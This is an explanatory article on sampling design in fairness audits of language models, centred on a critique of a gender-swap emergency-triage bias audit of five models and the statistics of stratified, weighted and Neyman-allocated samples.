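# Stratified and Prevalence-Weighted Samples in Fairness Audits of Language Models

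## What a fairness audit of a language model measures, and on which cases

A fairness audit of a language model tests whether the model treats some groups of people worse than others. The auditor assembles a set of cases, such as job applications or patient records, submits them to the model and compares its decisions across groups. The result depends on both the model's behavior and the cases the auditor chose.

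Most auditors see only a model's answers, because companies usually offer these models through an interface that hides the weights and the training data. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the auditor's questions and the model's answers as the only evidence worth trusting. The auditor in their account can be a state regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users. Some laws now require the auditor to be independent. *NYC Local Law 144*, which covers automated hiring tools, defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", and employers who use such tools must commission one every year, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that set up a state registry of AI auditors and a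 framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The burden of proof in a fairness audit can depend on who runs it. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest that an outside auditor presume any disparity is within tolerance and declare the model unfair only if the data contradict this. A developer's internal team might prefer to presume that the disparity exceeds tolerance until the data show otherwise.

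### Emergency triage and the five-level scale

Triage is the rapid sorting of patients arriving at an emergency department so that staff treat the most urgent cases first. US hospitals mostly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5, the least. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it.

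The nurse works through four questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, gets level 1. A patient who is at high risk of getting worse, confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the visit will require, counting all laboratory tests as one kind and a scan as another. A patient who needs several kinds gets level 3, one kind level 4, and none level 5. The nurse checks vital signs last, and a dangerous reading can move the patient to a more urgent level.

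Undertriage means assigning a less urgent level than the patient's condition calls for, which can delay important treatment. Overtriage means assigning a more urgent level than necessary, which uses up staff and beds that other patients need. Both are common. The handbook cites studies in which nurses chose the correct level 59% of the time. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the levels nurses assigned in 5.3 million visits to 21 California hospitals with the care those patients went on to receive. They estimated that about a third of the levels were wrong, most of them too urgent. The handbook also warns of bias by race, age and gender, such as inaccurate triage of women with chest pain.

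Hospitals are piloting language models as an aid to this decision, and the models may carry the same bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested five models for it. They used written case summaries from a Boston hospital's records and balanced the sample by urgency and complaint.

### Comparing groups across real cases

An auditor can measure disparity by running real cases through the model and comparing the results for groups such as women and men. The auditor first decides what counts as a positive decision. In triage, a natural choice is an urgent rating (ESI 1 or 2).

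The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between the shares of two groups that receive the positive decision:

P(urgent rating | woman) − P(urgent rating | man)

Some auditors report only the absolute size of the gap between groups, which hides which group came off worse. The gap is easy to compute because it requires only the model's answers and each person's group, but it is hard to interpret on its own. For example, the women who come to a hospital may differ from the men in how ill they are, so a gap could reflect the patients rather than the model.

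Other measures compare the model's answer with a *reference label*, which is a recorded human decision or outcome. The *true positive rate* is the share of cases labeled urgent that the model also rates urgent. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases labeled non-urgent that the model rates urgent. Suppose nurses rated 100 women urgent and 200 not urgent, and the model rated 80 of the 100 and 30 of the 200 urgent. Its true positive rate for women is 80% and its false positive rate is 15%. The auditor calculates the same two rates for men and compares them with the rates for women.

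A model is *calibrated* across groups if each answer it gives is followed by the same outcome rate in every group. For example, among patients the model places at level 3, the same share of women and men should later need admission to hospital.

A model can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Young and Matthews cite a proof by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that, when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, the criteria cannot all hold at once except in degenerate cases. The measures can also miss bias in the reference labels. Suppose nurses undertriage women with chest pain, and their decisions are used as the labels. A model that copied every decision would reproduce the nurses' bias in full, but it would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so neither measure would show a gap.

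### Changing one detail within a case

In the other usual method, the auditor writes a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one case that differ only in a demographic detail. One version might describe a 59-year-old woman and the other a 59-year-old man, with the same complaint, pulse, blood pressure and medications. If the model answers differently, the clinical facts cannot be the reason. This method does not compare unlike patients or rely on nurses' labels.

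The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the decision changes, regardless of direction. If 100 of 1,000 pairs flip, the flip rate is 10% whether the female version fares worse in 50 of them or in 90, so auditors report a directional measure alongside it. They also need to know how often the model gives different answers to identical inputs.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, show how far the flip rate and the net difference can diverge. To study human triage decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital, they trained a model to imitate the recorded decisions, then swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 records. The predicted level changed in 8.4% of pairs. Most of those changes cancelled out, leaving the female version 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get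 the less urgent level. On American records, the flip rate was 28.2% and the net difference 2.2 points.

Pairs show only how the model responds to the detail that the auditor edited. They miss any disadvantage that reaches the model by another route, for instance if staff describe women's pain in different words from men's. A flip rate is also an average over cases. The Bordeaux team ran their comparison on the hospital's whole test set, so their average reflects the patients in those records. If they had picked equal numbers from each level of urgency, the same model could have produced a different flip rate.

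### Target population, sampling frame and case mix

The *target population* is the set of cases that the deployed system will decide, at a stated place and time. For a lender's model, Singh and colleagues give the example of loan applicants from the area where the lender operates. The *sampling frame* is the list or database from which the auditor draws cases, and it may cover entirely different cases from the target population. For example, an auditor might use an archive of visits to one hospital ten years ago to audit a model that a different hospital will use next year.

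A *stratum* is the set of cases in one category, such as chest pain at level 2. The *prevalence* of a category is its share of the target population. The *case mix* is the full set of these shares.

Case mix varies a good deal between places that use the same scale. In the California visits that Sax and colleagues studied, 0.6% of patients were at level 1 and 19.7% at level 4. The shares were 5.9% and 6.8% in the Boston records that Young and Matthews used for their audit, after they removed unsuitable cases. If a model mishandled only level 1 patients, the same model would therefore fail about ten times as large a share of patients in Boston as in California.

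### A toy example with chest pain

Suppose a model disadvantages only women with chest pain. It rates 60% of men with chest pain as urgent and 50% of women with chest pain, a gap of 10 percentage points. For every other complaint, it rates 40% of men and 40% of women as urgent. Suppose also that chest pain is equally common among the women and the men.

An auditor who wants to examine chest pain cases closely builds a sample in which they make up half the cases. But at the hospital that plans to use the model, chest pain accounts for 8% of visits, the same share as in the Boston records.

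| Cases | Women rated urgent | Men rated urgent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain only | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| All other complaints | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Audit sample, half chest pain | 45% | 50% | 5 points |
| Hospital population, 8% chest pain | 40.8% | 41.6% | 0.8 points |

The overall gap is the chest-pain gap multiplied by the share of chest-pain cases, which gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 points in the sample and 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points in the hospital. Both are correct averages, the first across the cases the auditor chose and the second across the patients the hospital will see. The 0.8 points amount to 8 fewer urgent ratings per 1,000 women than if the model had treated them as it treats men. All 8 fall on the 80 women with chest pain, for whom the gap is still 10 points, so a small population average does not rule out a serious problem in one stratum.

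The choice of average can decide whether the model passes. Young and Matthews accept a demographic parity difference below 5 points. The toy model narrowly fails that test on the audit sample but easily passes it on the hospital's patients.

In statistics, an *estimand* is the exact quantity, in an exact population, that a study tries to estimate. "The gender gap" is too vague to be an estimand, but "the difference in urgent ratings between women and men among adults who visit this hospital in 2027" is specific enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction for AI tests in general. Its *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across all similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators often report a single score without specifying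 which they mean.

Estimates can vary much more on real data than in the toy example. Biswas and colleagues had a language model judge whether online comments were toxic, then divided the comments among 20 simulated auditors, who each computed a demographic parity difference for that same model from their own share. The middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14 when every auditor held a similar mix of comments and 1.81 when the mixes differed most, on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. With the most different mixes, many auditors found a disparity in the opposite direction from the true one.

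### Stratified samples and representative samples

An audit sample can be both stratified and representative. To stratify, the auditor divides the frame into strata and samples within each. The resulting sample is representative if each kind of case appears in it about as often as in the target population, which happens when the auditor draws from every stratum in proportion to its prevalence.

A *balanced sample* has roughly equal numbers from each stratum, so it is not representative unless the strata happen to be equally common. The auditor can still get a population figure from it by weighting the strata to match their shares of the population. Pollsters do this routinely. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a 2016 survey designed to study Hispanic Americans in depth. An ordinary survey that March had reached 291 Hispanic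 respondents out of 2,254, too few for the planned analysis. In June the researchers deliberately recruited more and reached 543 out of 2,245, or 24% of the sample, against 15% of the population. For results about the whole country, they gave each Hispanic respondent less weight so that the group counted for 15%.

The auditor in the toy example can do the same without testing new cases. The sample with half chest-pain cases already shows a gap of 10 points in one stratum and none in the other. An *unweighted average*, which counts every sampled case equally, gives a gap of 5 points, while a *weighted average*, which counts each stratum by its prevalence, gives 0.8 points. The auditor needs to know the prevalence of each stratum, and the weights correct only for the categories used to compute them.

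So the error lies in reporting the unweighted average of a balanced sample as a figure for the population. When a sample does not match the target population, Singh and colleagues advise auditors to state their conclusions in terms of the population they sampled. Young and Matthews do this in their methods section. They describe their metrics as the models' behaviour "under controlled auditing conditions" and add that projecting the effect on real patients would require prevalence-weighted estimates.

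## A triage audit that balanced its cases by urgency and complaint

EQUITRIAGE, published by Young and Matthews in May 2026, tested whether language models assign a patient a different urgency level when only the patient's gender and name change, and whether a different prompt could prevent this. To have enough cases of every kind, they built a sample very different from the hospital's usual mix of patients.

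### From hospital records to written cases

The cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Young and Matthews kept adults with a recorded ESI level and complaint. They dropped 4,577 obstetric visits, for which swapping the patient's gender would make no sense, and 6,155 patients who left before anyone saw them. The remaining 407,428 visits, 53.8% of them by women, are the audit's sampling frame.

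Young and Matthews sorted these visits into eight complaint categories by searching the complaint text for keywords such as "chest tightness" or "laceration". Eight complaints and five ESI levels make 40 possible strata. They drew visits at random within strata, aiming for balance across levels and complaints, and ended up with 9,368 cases. The categories overlap. For example, "weakness" is a keyword for both neurological and general medical complaints, and 41 visits entered the sample twice under different strata. Removing them barely changed the results.

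Each case became a *vignette*, a short summary with the patient's name, age, gender, complaint, vital signs, pain score and medications. One describes Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain who is breathing 46 times a minute. The details come from a database of the hospital's records that contains no names, so Young and Matthews added first names from lists that matched each patient's recorded gender and race. The vignettes leave out much of what a triage nurse would notice, such as whether the patient can walk.

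### The sample beside the hospital's patients

The table compares the share of each category among the 407,428 visits with the share it would have in a perfectly balanced sample.

| Category | Share of hospital visits | Share if perfectly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 (most urgent) | 5.9% | 20% |
| ESI 2 | 33.5% | 20% |
| ESI 3 | 53.6% | 20% |
| ESI 4 | 6.8% | 20% |
| ESI 5 (least urgent) | 0.2% | 20% |
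| General medical | 40.6% | 12.5% |
| Abdominal pain | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Trauma | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Neurological | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| Chest pain | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Psychiatric | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Respiratory | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Other pain | 4.9% | 12.5% |

The actual sample is not perfectly balanced. Young and Matthews report that level 1 cases make up 16.8% of it, nearly three times their share of hospital visits. They do not give the shares of the other levels or of the complaints, or the number of cases in each stratum.

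Other counts from the same database narrow down the missing figures. Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* that level 5 made up 0.26% of all 425,087 visits, or about 1,100. That is too few to fill a fifth of the EQUITRIAGE sample, which would take about 1,870 cases. Even if Young and Matthews had used every level 5 visit, level 5 could make up only about 12% of their sample. Levels 2, 3 and 4 must therefore account for at least 71%, or nearly 24% each on average. If those three levels are roughly equal, level 3 falls from over half of visits to about a quarter of the sample, and level 4's share more than triples.

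Albalawi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a smaller, exactly balanced sample of 1,000 cases from this database, with 200 at each urgency level and equal numbers of men and women.

### Balanced by the nurse's judgment

The strata use the ESI level that the triage nurse recorded when the patient arrived. Young and Matthews call this level the "ground truth", but it is a quick judgment of how urgent the case looked and does not record what happened to the patient later.

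The two can differ a good deal. *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) covers 441,437 adult visits from an earlier release of the same hospital's data. It defines a critical outcome as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Of the 25,363 visits at level 1, 35% had a critical outcome, and 21% did not lead to a hospital admission. Some of those patients may have needed lifesaving treatment on arrival and then recovered quickly, so the figures do not show that the nurses were wrong. But level 2 visits had more critical outcomes than level 1 visits (14,099 against 8,888), and level 3 visits had another 3,176. A sample balanced by critical outcome would therefore contain different patients from one balanced by triage level.

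Any gender bias in the nurses' decisions can also shape the sample. If a nurse assigned a seriously ill woman to level 3, the audit puts her case in the level 3 stratum, which determines how much cases like hers count in the average flip rate. Young and Matthews used hospital admissions for a separate calibration check, but not to choose the sample.

### Pairs, models and prompts

Young and Matthews wrote a second version of each vignette with the opposite gender and a new first name from the same racial group. For example, Keisha became DeShawn, but the age, complaint and vital signs stayed the same. They did not pair 22 vignettes whose complaints applied to only one sex, such as a prostate problem, which left 9,346 counterfactual pairs.

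They tested five models from five companies: Google's Gemini-3-Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano. Each model answered every vignette under four prompts:

- The *baseline* prompt tells the model to act as an experienced triage nurse, assign an ESI level and justify it briefly.
- The *chain-of-thought* prompt asks it to reason step by step through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources the patient will need.
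- The *debiased* prompt tells it to judge only clinical severity and to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- The *blind* prompt uses the baseline instructions but removes the patient's name, age and gender from the vignette.

Before testing any model, Young and Matthews decided to attribute a flip rate below 5% to chance and to treat a rate above 15% as systematic bias. The full test produced 374,275 usable answers.

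### How often the level changed, and for whom

All five models exceeded the 5% threshold under the baseline prompt, with flip rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. Young and Matthews report the direction of the flips as an *F/M ratio*, which is the number of flips that gave the female version the less urgent level divided by the number that gave it to the male version. A ratio of 1 means that both versions received the less urgent level equally often. They call the less urgent answer "undertriage", although the test does not establish which of the two answers was right.

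An F/M ratio does not show how many patients a bias affects, because a model with very few flips can have a high ratio. The flip rate and the ratio together give the net difference between the two versions:

net difference = flip rate × (F/M ratio − 1) / (F/M ratio + 1)

For DeepSeek-V3.1 this is 12.0 × 1.15 / 3.15, or about 4.4 percentage points. In every 1,000 pairs, the female version got the less urgent level about 44 more times than the male version. The table gives the same calculation for each model and the flip rate under the blind prompt.

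| Model | Flip rate, baseline | F/M ratio, baseline (95% interval) | Net difference against women, in points | Flip rate, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5 | 13.5% |
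| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8 | 63.5% |

Only DeepSeek and Gemini clearly disadvantaged the female version. Nemotron changed its answer far more often than any other model, but its changes were nearly balanced between the two directions, with a slight net disadvantage to the male version. The intervals for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral include 1, so their results are compatible with no directional bias.

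Young and Matthews say their F/M ratios show a "substantially larger" bias than the 2.1% they cite from the Bordeaux study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, but this compares a ratio with a percentage. In percentage points, DeepSeek's net difference of 4.4 is larger than both of the Bordeaux team's (1.1 on the French records and 2.2 on the American ones, which come from the same Boston hospital), but Gemini's 1.7 falls between them. The French result corresponds to an F/M ratio of about 1.3, close to Gemini's. Young and Matthews suggest that differences in metrics, models and hospitals explain the gap between the studies. They do not mention that the Bordeaux team averaged over whole test sets, while their own averages come from a balanced sample.

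### How many flips are noise

Auditors usually try to stop a model from varying its answers to the same question by setting its *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Young and Matthews did this, but small variations can remain, so they ran 500 vignettes through Gemini twice to measure them. Of 499 usable pairs of answers, 2 differed (0.4%, with an interval from 0.05% to 1.4%). They conclude that all the effects they observed come from differences in the input, not noise.

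That conclusion is too strong for the other four models, which they did not retest. The blind results give a rough check, because the two versions of a pair differ only in name and gender. Once the blind prompt removes those details, the model receives the same text twice, so any remaining flip must come from the model or the service that runs it. Gemini flipped in only 0.5% of blind pairs, in line with the retest, while DeepSeek flipped in 11.9%, Mistral in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%. Each of these three models flipped on identical text about as often as it flipped across genders, or more often.

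Their baseline flip rates are therefore poor evidence of sensitivity to gender. The blind vignettes also omit the patient's age, which may make some cases harder to classify, so the baseline prompt could produce less noise than they do. Still, a 5% threshold for chance makes little sense for a model that may change its answer for no reason in more than a tenth of cases.

DeepSeek's F/M ratio is better evidence. Random flips should fall evenly on the two versions, and under the blind prompt they did, with a ratio of 1.00. When the prompt included the name, age and gender, the ratio rose to 2.15 while the flip rate stayed the same. One plausible explanation is that DeepSeek's answers vary between two urgency levels in many borderline cases, and that identifying the patient as a woman makes the less urgent level more likely.

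Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested for noise more directly in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. Before auditing ten open models on children's emergency cases, they ran each model five times on the same 352 cases. Seven models gave identical answers every time. One gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than 4% of cases, so they left it out of the bias analysis. Repeating this test in EQUITRIAGE would show how much of each baseline flip rate is noise.

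### What the prompts and the names changed

None of the alternative prompts worked for every model. Chain-of-thought reasoning made all five agree less with the nurses and raised the flip rate for four of them, including DeepSeek, whose rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Gemini's flip rate stayed flat only because it now put 93% of cases at level 1, which made flips unlikely. The instruction to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's F/M ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without changing its flip rate. For Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, the same instruction roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rate, to 34.3% and 38.1%.

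The main test changed the name and gender together, so Young and Matthews ran further tests on DeepSeek and Gemini to separate their effects. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave an F/M ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same gender and race, gave 1.02. The stated gender seems to cause much of DeepSeek's bias. For Gemini, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.00, so the bias appeared only when name and gender changed together. Gemini's result is harder to interpret because the extra tests used a different hosting service from the main test. On that service, its flip rate was 18.5% when only the name changed, well above the 11.7% for the full swap.

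### Differences between complaints and levels

Young and Matthews predicted that the bias would be largest for chest pain and psychiatric complaints. The prediction held for chest pain, where DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the male version in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. The ratios for psychiatric complaints were much lower, at 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini. DeepSeek's second-highest ratio was 3.88, for neurological complaints.

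Chest pain accounts for only a small part of DeepSeek's overall result, despite its striking ratio. A flip rate of 12.0% across 9,346 pairs means about 1,120 flips. At the overall ratio of 2.15, roughly 765 of these went against the female version and 356 against the male. Without the chest-pain pairs, the counts would be about 674 and 346, still a ratio of about 1.95.

The number of chest-pain cases in the sample would show how often the problem occurs. If chest pain made up exactly an eighth of the pairs, or about 1,170, DeepSeek would have flipped in 8.6% of them, less often than in the sample as a whole. The net difference would have been about 7 points against women.

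Gemini shows a similar pattern on level 1 cases. It gave the female version the less urgent level in 75 pairs and the male version in 37, its highest F/M ratio at any level. These 112 flips are about 7% of the roughly 1,570 level 1 cases, compared with a flip rate of 11.7% overall. Adding more level 1 cases to the sample would therefore lower Gemini's flip rate and raise its F/M ratio.

Gemini's ratio also rose with the patient's age, from 0.91 among those aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 among those 65 and over. Young and Matthews did not balance the sample by age, but choosing cases by urgency and complaint can still change the age mix. In the data that Xie and colleagues studied, admitted patients were 60 years old on average, and those sent home were 46.

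The models' accuracy varies by level too. They matched the nurse's level in 35% to 44% of cases. All five put too few patients at level 1, and Gemini placed 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients at level 2. Albalawi and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5.2, which recognised 19 of 200 level 1 cases when given only a patient's basic details, complaint, pain score and vital signs. In a sample with nearly three times the usual share of level 1 patients, this error counts nearly three times as much as usual in the accuracy figures.

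### Where the sampling note applies

Young and Matthews chose a balanced sample for statistical power. In an appendix, they call the resulting figures "not prevalence-calibrated for deployment" and repeat their advice to weight the results by prevalence before projecting them onto real patients.

The audit follows this advice by reporting, for each complaint, the number of pairs per 1,000 in which the female version got the less urgent level. It does not give a figure for the whole hospital. The chest-pain rate, for example, does not depend on how many trauma or psychiatric cases the sample contains, but it still depends on the mix of urgency levels among the chest-pain cases, which the sampling also changed.

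The flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% and the F/M ratios of 2.15 and 1.34 count every pair in the sample equally. The abstract gives these figures without mentioning that the sample was balanced. General medical complaints, the largest group at the hospital, count for far less in the sample than their 40.6% of visits. The 2.15 ratio describes pairs of vignettes in this sample, but Young and Matthews write in the discussion that DeepSeek had "female patients undertriaged more than twice as often as male patients", which sounds like a finding about the people who come to a hospital.

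Narrow confidence intervals do not solve this problem. Young and Matthews calculated theirs by repeatedly redrawing pairs from their sample, so the interval of 1.90 to 2.44 shows how precisely they measured DeepSeek's ratio for that sample's mix of cases. The ratio for the hospital's patients could lie outside it.

They also argue that the paired design "controls for population differences by comparing each vignette against itself". This holds within each pair but not for the average across pairs. DeepSeek's F/M ratio ranges from 1.45 for psychiatric complaints to 9.1 for chest pain, so a different mix of complaints could change the model's overall ratio.

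## Why auditors oversample rare cases

Young and Matthews balanced their sample to gain statistical *power*, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Suppose a model's flips give the female version the less urgent level twice as often as the male version. An audit with only 10 flips has about a 10% chance of detecting this bias with a standard test, because an unbiased model can easily produce a 7–3 split by luck. With 100 flips, the chance is about 90%.

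A small audit that finds no bias is weak evidence that the model is fair. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies ways of finding bias in a model's internal representations, advises auditors to decide beforehand on the smallest bias that matters. If the sample is too small to reveal a bias of that size, they should report a null result as underpowered.

Access to a model's internals does little to make up for a shortage of cases. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated the demographic parity difference of each from 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the estimation method was powerful enough to use them, while access to the internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. Demographic parity difference is the difference between two averages of the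 model's answers, so the auditor mostly needs more answers. This explanation should also apply to language models, although the classifiers were far simpler.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases needed to compare two groups:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [σ₁² / p₁ + σ₂² / (1 − p₁)] / (τ − t)²

- n is the total number of cases, and p₁ is the share of them that come from group 1.
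- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the measure in the two groups, meaning how much it varies from case to case.
- τ is the gap that the auditor wants to be able to detect, and t is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate.
- z_α controls false alarms. It is 1.96 in their examples, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.
- z_β sets the power. It is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so an auditor needs four times as many cases to detect a gap half as large. The formula is also slightly conservative because it uses 1.96, which makes the sample about a quarter larger than 1.64 would. The lower value would be enough because the audit tests for a disparity in only one direction.

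Singh and colleagues apply the formula to a model that predicts whether Americans have high incomes. It predicted high incomes for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people. With no tolerance for disparity, an auditor would need about 855 people to detect this gap, split almost equally between the groups. But Black people made up only 7% of the data. If the auditor sampled the groups in those proportions, they would need about 3,400 people by the same formula, four times as many, because the estimate for the smaller group would be less precise.

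The variances depend on the fairness measure. For a simple yes-or-no rate M, such as the share of patients rated urgent, the variance is M(1 − M). Other measures use only a fraction q of the sampled cases, so n cases provide only nq useful ones, and the variance per sampled case becomes M(1 − M) / q. In the table, P is the share of cases labeled urgent and R is the share that the model rates urgent.

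| Measure (M) | Cases that count | Variance per sampled case |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated urgent | All | M(1 − M) |
| True positive rate | Labeled urgent | M(1 − M) / P |
| False positive rate | Labeled non-urgent | M(1 − M) / (1 − P) |
| Share of urgent ratings that match the label | Rated urgent | M(1 − M) / R |
| Share of non-urgent ratings that match the label | Rated non-urgent | M(1 − M) / (1 − R) |

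About 39% of the Boston patients were at level 1 or 2, so an auditor who sampled each level in proportion to its share of patients would need about 2.5 patients for each one that counts toward the true positive rate. In the income example, the required sample rises from 855 for demographic parity to 1,379 for the true positive rate, even though the gap between groups is larger for the true positive rate. Comparing the share of negative predictions that are correct requires a sample of 846,671, because the groups differ by only 0.3 percentage points on that measure.

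### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

*Proportional allocation* produces a representative sample, and *equal allocation* produces a balanced one. *Neyman allocation* also accounts for variability. It is named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934, although Tchuprov had reached the same solution in 1923.

For a comparison of two groups, Neyman allocation samples each in proportion to its standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance:

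p₁ = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

Sampling equal numbers from two groups is best only if the standard deviation is the same in both. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, but nurses label 10% of one group urgent and 40% of the other. The standard deviation is then twice as large in the group with fewer urgent cases, so that group should supply two-thirds of the sample. An equal split would need only about 11% more cases for the same power.

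An auditor who wants an average over the whole population needs a different version of the rule. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) gives the number of cases for each stratum k as

n_k = n × N_k σ_k / Σ N_k σ_k

where N_k is the size of the stratum in the population and the sum runs over all strata. Large strata get more cases because they count for more in the average. The table divides 1,000 counterfactual pairs among the Boston urgency levels, using invented flip rates of 7% at level 1, 10% at levels 2 and 5, and 15% at levels 3 and 4.

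| Level | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI 1 | 59 | 200 | 45 |
| ESI 2 | 335 | 200 | 303 |
| ESI 3 | 536 | 200 | 577 |
| ESI 4 | 68 | 200 | 73 |
| ESI 5 | 2 | 200 | 2 |

The Neyman sample is much closer to the proportional sample than to the equal one. The reason to oversample level 1 or level 5 here is therefore to learn about those levels themselves, not to estimate the hospital-wide flip rate more precisely.

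Neyman allocation also requires the auditor to know the variability in advance. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating it from earlier audits or a small pilot study. A bad estimate can make the average less precise than it would be under proportional allocation. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested these methods on image classifiers and found proportional allocation consistently reliable. On one dataset, stratifying took as many labeled images as simple random sampling to reach the same precision, but on another it took only about a tenth as many. Neyman allocation sometimes improved on proportional allocation.

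An allocation can also require more cases than a stratum contains, as splitting the sample into equal fifths would have done for level 5 in the triage audit. The usual solution is to take every case in that stratum and divide the rest of the sample among the other strata by the same rule, repeating the step if another stratum has too few cases. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) proves that this procedure gives the most precise population estimate when the rule is Neyman allocation.

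### Why only the flips count in a paired test

In a counterfactual audit, a pair that receives the same level twice doesn't show which version the model favors. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, therefore uses only the pairs whose levels differ. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains that if there is no bias, the direction of each such pair is like the toss of a fair coin. Auditors use the test to check whether the observed split is too uneven for a fair coin.

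A result needs at least six flips to be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, even if they all go in the same direction. Five flips would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, counting both directions.

Medical researchers plan paired studies from the share of pairs that differ and the net difference between the two versions. The formula in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, reduces to roughly this when the net difference is small:

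pairs needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × flip rate / (net difference)²

Suppose a model flips in 12% of pairs with an F/M ratio of 2, for a net difference of 4 percentage points. An auditor needs about 590 pairs to detect that difference, and about 71 of them will flip. The auditor would need about 4,700 patients to detect a 4-point gap between separate groups of women and men, with about 40% rated urgent. Pairs are more efficient because differences between patients do not obscure the effect of gender.

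Random flips reduce this advantage because they raise the flip rate without changing the net difference. Nemotron flipped in 43.8% of pairs with a net difference of 1.8 points, and an auditor would need about 10,000 pairs to detect that difference reliably. With the same net difference but a flip rate of 12%, about 2,800 pairs would be enough.

### Did the triage audit need a balanced sample?

The audit needed to oversample rare cases for some of its findings. The table compares the number of flips in the balanced sample with the number that a representative sample of the same size would probably have produced. The last column shows how many flips are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the observed ratio.

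| Finding | F/M ratio | Flips, balanced | Flips, representative | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all cases | 2.15 | 1,120 | 1,120 | 59 |
| Gemini, all cases | 1.34 | 1,098 | 1,098 | 370 |
| DeepSeek, chest pain | 9.1 | 101 | 64 | 12 |
| DeepSeek, respiratory | 2.00 | 140 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, psychiatric | 1.45 | 140 | 76 | 230 |
| Gemini, level 1 | 2.03 | 112 | 39 | 68 |
| Level 5, if the ratio were 2 | 2.00 | At most 100 | 2 | 71 |

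The representative counts assume that flip rates within each category stay the same, although a representative sample would also change the mix of urgency levels within each complaint. Young and Matthews do not report flip counts for respiratory or psychiatric complaints or for level 5, so those rows use an assumed flip rate of 12%. The complaint rows also assume that each complaint made up an eighth of the balanced sample.

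Detecting either overall ratio did not require a balanced sample. A representative sample might have produced different ratios, but it would have contained more than enough flips to detect ratios of this size. The chest-pain disparity would also have been detectable. Chest pain would have fallen from about 12.5% of the sample to 8%, reducing DeepSeek's flips against the female version from 91 to about 58 and those against the male version from 10 to about 6. An unbiased model would almost never produce such a lopsided split.

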